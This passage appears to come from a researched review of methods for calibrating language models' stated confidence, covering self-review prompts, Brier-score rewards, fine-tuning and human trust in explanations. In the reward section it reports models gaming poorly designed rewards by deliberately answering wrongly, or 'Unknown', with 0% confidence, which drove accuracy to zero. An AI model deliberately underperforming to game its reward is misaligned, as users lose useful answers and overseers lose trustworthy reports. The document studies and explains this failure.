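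Mei and colleagues then tested whether a model could correct its confidence by reviewing its reasoning. A new session, with no memory of the first, received the question, the reasoning and the answer. It had to rate the answer without changing it. One prompt was neutral, a second asked the model to identify flaws, and a third also asked for flaws but omitted the original confidence.

In one example, a model had to give the year of an artist's commission. It reasoned from the artist's age and answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. When it reviewed its answer, it flagged its reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

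On average across three models, the neutral review made calibration slightly worse, while the two critical reviews improved it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

| Model | First confidence | Neutral review | Find the flaws | Find the flaws, first confidence hidden |
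|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Claude found no significant flaws when it reviewed its own chemistry reasoning, even though the prompts attributed the reasoning to another model. This suggests that a similar fix Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested for models' overconfidence in their own answers may not work for every model.

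Asking a model for flaws could also lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That would improve ECE on a set like SimpleQA, where every model scored below 40%, without helping anyone find the mistakes. The harshest prompt slightly worsened ECE on an easier set, as expected if confidence fell on all answers. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so this explanation can't be ruled out from their results.

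### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, and such a reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes subtracting the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, its average penalty is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24.$$

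If it states 90%, the penalty is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.4 \times 0.9^2 = 0.33.$$

*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that including the Brier score in a model's training reward substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Ordinary training for correctness made calibration worse. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its real chance of being right.

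The Brier score can't be the whole reward, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they trained a small Qwen model with the Brier score as the only reward, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

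A reward for right answers fixes the problem if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. Let the model earn 1 point for a right answer and lose $k$ times the Brier score. If its chance of being right is $p$ and it reports that honestly, its average reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k = 1$, the average score is $p^2$, which is always positive, so a model does better by trying than by failing on purpose and earning 0. With $k = 2$, the average score is $p(2p - 1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model with a 30% chance would then average −0.12 for its best attempt, so it does better by failing on purpose.

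Tan and colleagues tested this on questions about a set of documents from which they had randomly removed two. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy after training with each reward.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
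| Minus the Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the penalty did the most relative damage on hard questions. It did no clear harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced the model's accuracy to zero on another. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated if "Unknown" counts as wrong. In diagnosing an outage, that answer would leave out useful information, because an engineer can use even a 30% suspicion to decide where to look first.

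The choice of scoring rule also matters. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof behind this training covers only a particular class of proper scoring rules. Tan and colleagues found that this class excludes the logarithmic score, a common alternative. If the logarithmic score is added at full weight to the reward for right answers, a model does better by giving up than by trying whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

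Developers can also choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier score penalises a figure that is 20 points too high as much as one that is 20 points too low. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives $c$ points for a right answer and $c + \ln(1 - c)$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 80% instead of 60% lowers the average reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. This reward would suit a system that restarts servers automatically, where false certainty does the most harm. But on the easy questions in one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 33% with this reward, compared with 51% with the Brier version. All three models in the study were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.

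*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by having the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Separating the two matters for diagnosis because a model can name the right program for a bad reason.

### Which gains carry over?

Training can also use examples of well-calibrated answers instead of rewards. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini each question ten times, counted how many answers agreed, and looked up how accurate the model was at each level of agreement. They then trained the model to give its most common answer and state that accuracy as its confidence. On difficult exam questions, eight matching answers out of ten might mean only 35% accuracy, so the model would learn to state 35%. After training, it could state a confidence from a single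 attempt.

| Questions | Used in training | AUROC before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | yes | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.61, 0.04 |
| School mathematics | yes | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.75, 0.06 |
| Trivia | yes | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.08 |
| Common misconceptions | no | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| Medicine | no | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| Law | no | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |

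(The test questions in the first three rows were new to the model, but came from the same collections as the training questions.)

Accuracy barely changed, so the higher AUROC reflects better discrimination. The large falls in ECE need more caution because the test sets, like the training sets, excluded many questions on which all ten answers agreed. This left questions the model often got wrong, which explains how it could have an ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics. On an ordinary mix of questions, it would have had less overconfidence to correct.

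Discrimination improved on all three new subjects, but calibration worsened on common misconceptions. The model may have learned from the difficult training questions to be less confident in general, which would worsen its calibration where it was already good. An assistant trained on one company's outages could likewise become less well calibrated at a company whose outages are easier to diagnose.

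Training on ratings didn't help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice didn't improve its ratings. Training on both tasks gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on the new subjects than training on ratings alone. ECE fell to 0.15 for both medicine and law and 0.13 for misconceptions, though the misconceptions figure was still worse than before any training. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings also improved, but it did worse at the comparisons than when it trained on comparisons alone. By analogy, a model trained to rate its diagnoses might not get better at ranking possible causes or predicting what would change its answer.

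### What readers make of it

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its explanations don't convey its uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities.

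The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimate. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers picked many that were hard for the models, so accuracy was only 50% to 63%. People who are used to better answers from chatbots would guess too high.

Across the three models, people trusted answers more with long explanations than with short ones, and least with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But people were no better at spotting wrong answers with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

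People responded sensibly to the phrases "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", which the researchers had assigned regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the phrases to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit its token probability. In this subset, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence. People might learn to rely on such wording more, or stop noticing it after a while. The wording would also be overconfident wherever the token probability was.

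Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that explanations had little effect on people's accuracy or on how closely their confidence tracked it. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People with a neutral explanation followed the AI's prediction more often than people with no explanation. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

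The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Marusich and colleagues measured how steeply accuracy rose with confidence, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. If explanations had raised everyone's confidence equally on every decision, that measure might not have changed. Their participants rated their own decisions, could see the facts of each case, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. The explanations varied in how persuasive they were, but no one tried to match their wording to the model's actual confidence. Both studies suggest that a plausible explanation can raise trust without helping people recognise errors. A designer could leave the explanation out of a trivia answer, but not out of a diagnosis, where the explanation is what the user asked for.

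### Where would the right answers come from?

Training a model to state its confidence accurately requires many examples with known answers. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth used 4,800 questions, all from collections with an answer key. Sets of that size for causal explanations come mainly from simulations and deliberately planted faults, and even these sources are limited. Bi and colleagues screened public collections and found only a few hundred usable server failures.

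A model trained on planted faults could learn confidence levels that are accurate only on the test system. Suppose it learns to assign 90% confidence to its explanations of refused connections, because 90% of them are right in simulations where every fault leaves a trace in the logs. If a third of real outages with the same symptoms have causes outside the logs, such as the clean-up rule on Amazon's cloud, its accuracy across all such outages would be only about 60%.

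Errors in the answer key cause another problem, because the model is rewarded for predicting the key. Wrong labels that make a well-calibrated assistant look overconfident in a test would, if used in training, lead it to state too little confidence. Tan and colleagues also assume in their mathematics that every answer is completely right or completely wrong, but many explanations are only partly right.

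One of Steyvers, Belem and Smyth's control experiments suggests that developers could calibrate a model with fewer known causes. When they trained the model to state its raw level of agreement, without converting it to accuracy, discrimination improved just as much, but ECE on expert knowledge was 0.31 instead of 0.05. The model therefore didn't need an answer key to learn which answers were less reliable, only to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. Developers could use thousands of unsolved outages to train the model to state its agreement, and a few hundred solved ones to convert that agreement to accuracy. This wouldn't catch the diagnoses that a model gets wrong in the same way every time.

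Models' explanations of their own answers are easier to train on, because an experimenter can check them by deleting a log line and asking again to see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues have already used planted hints to train models to predict changes in their own answers. Adding a Brier penalty would also train the models to state how sure they are of each prediction, using as many examples as the developer can run.
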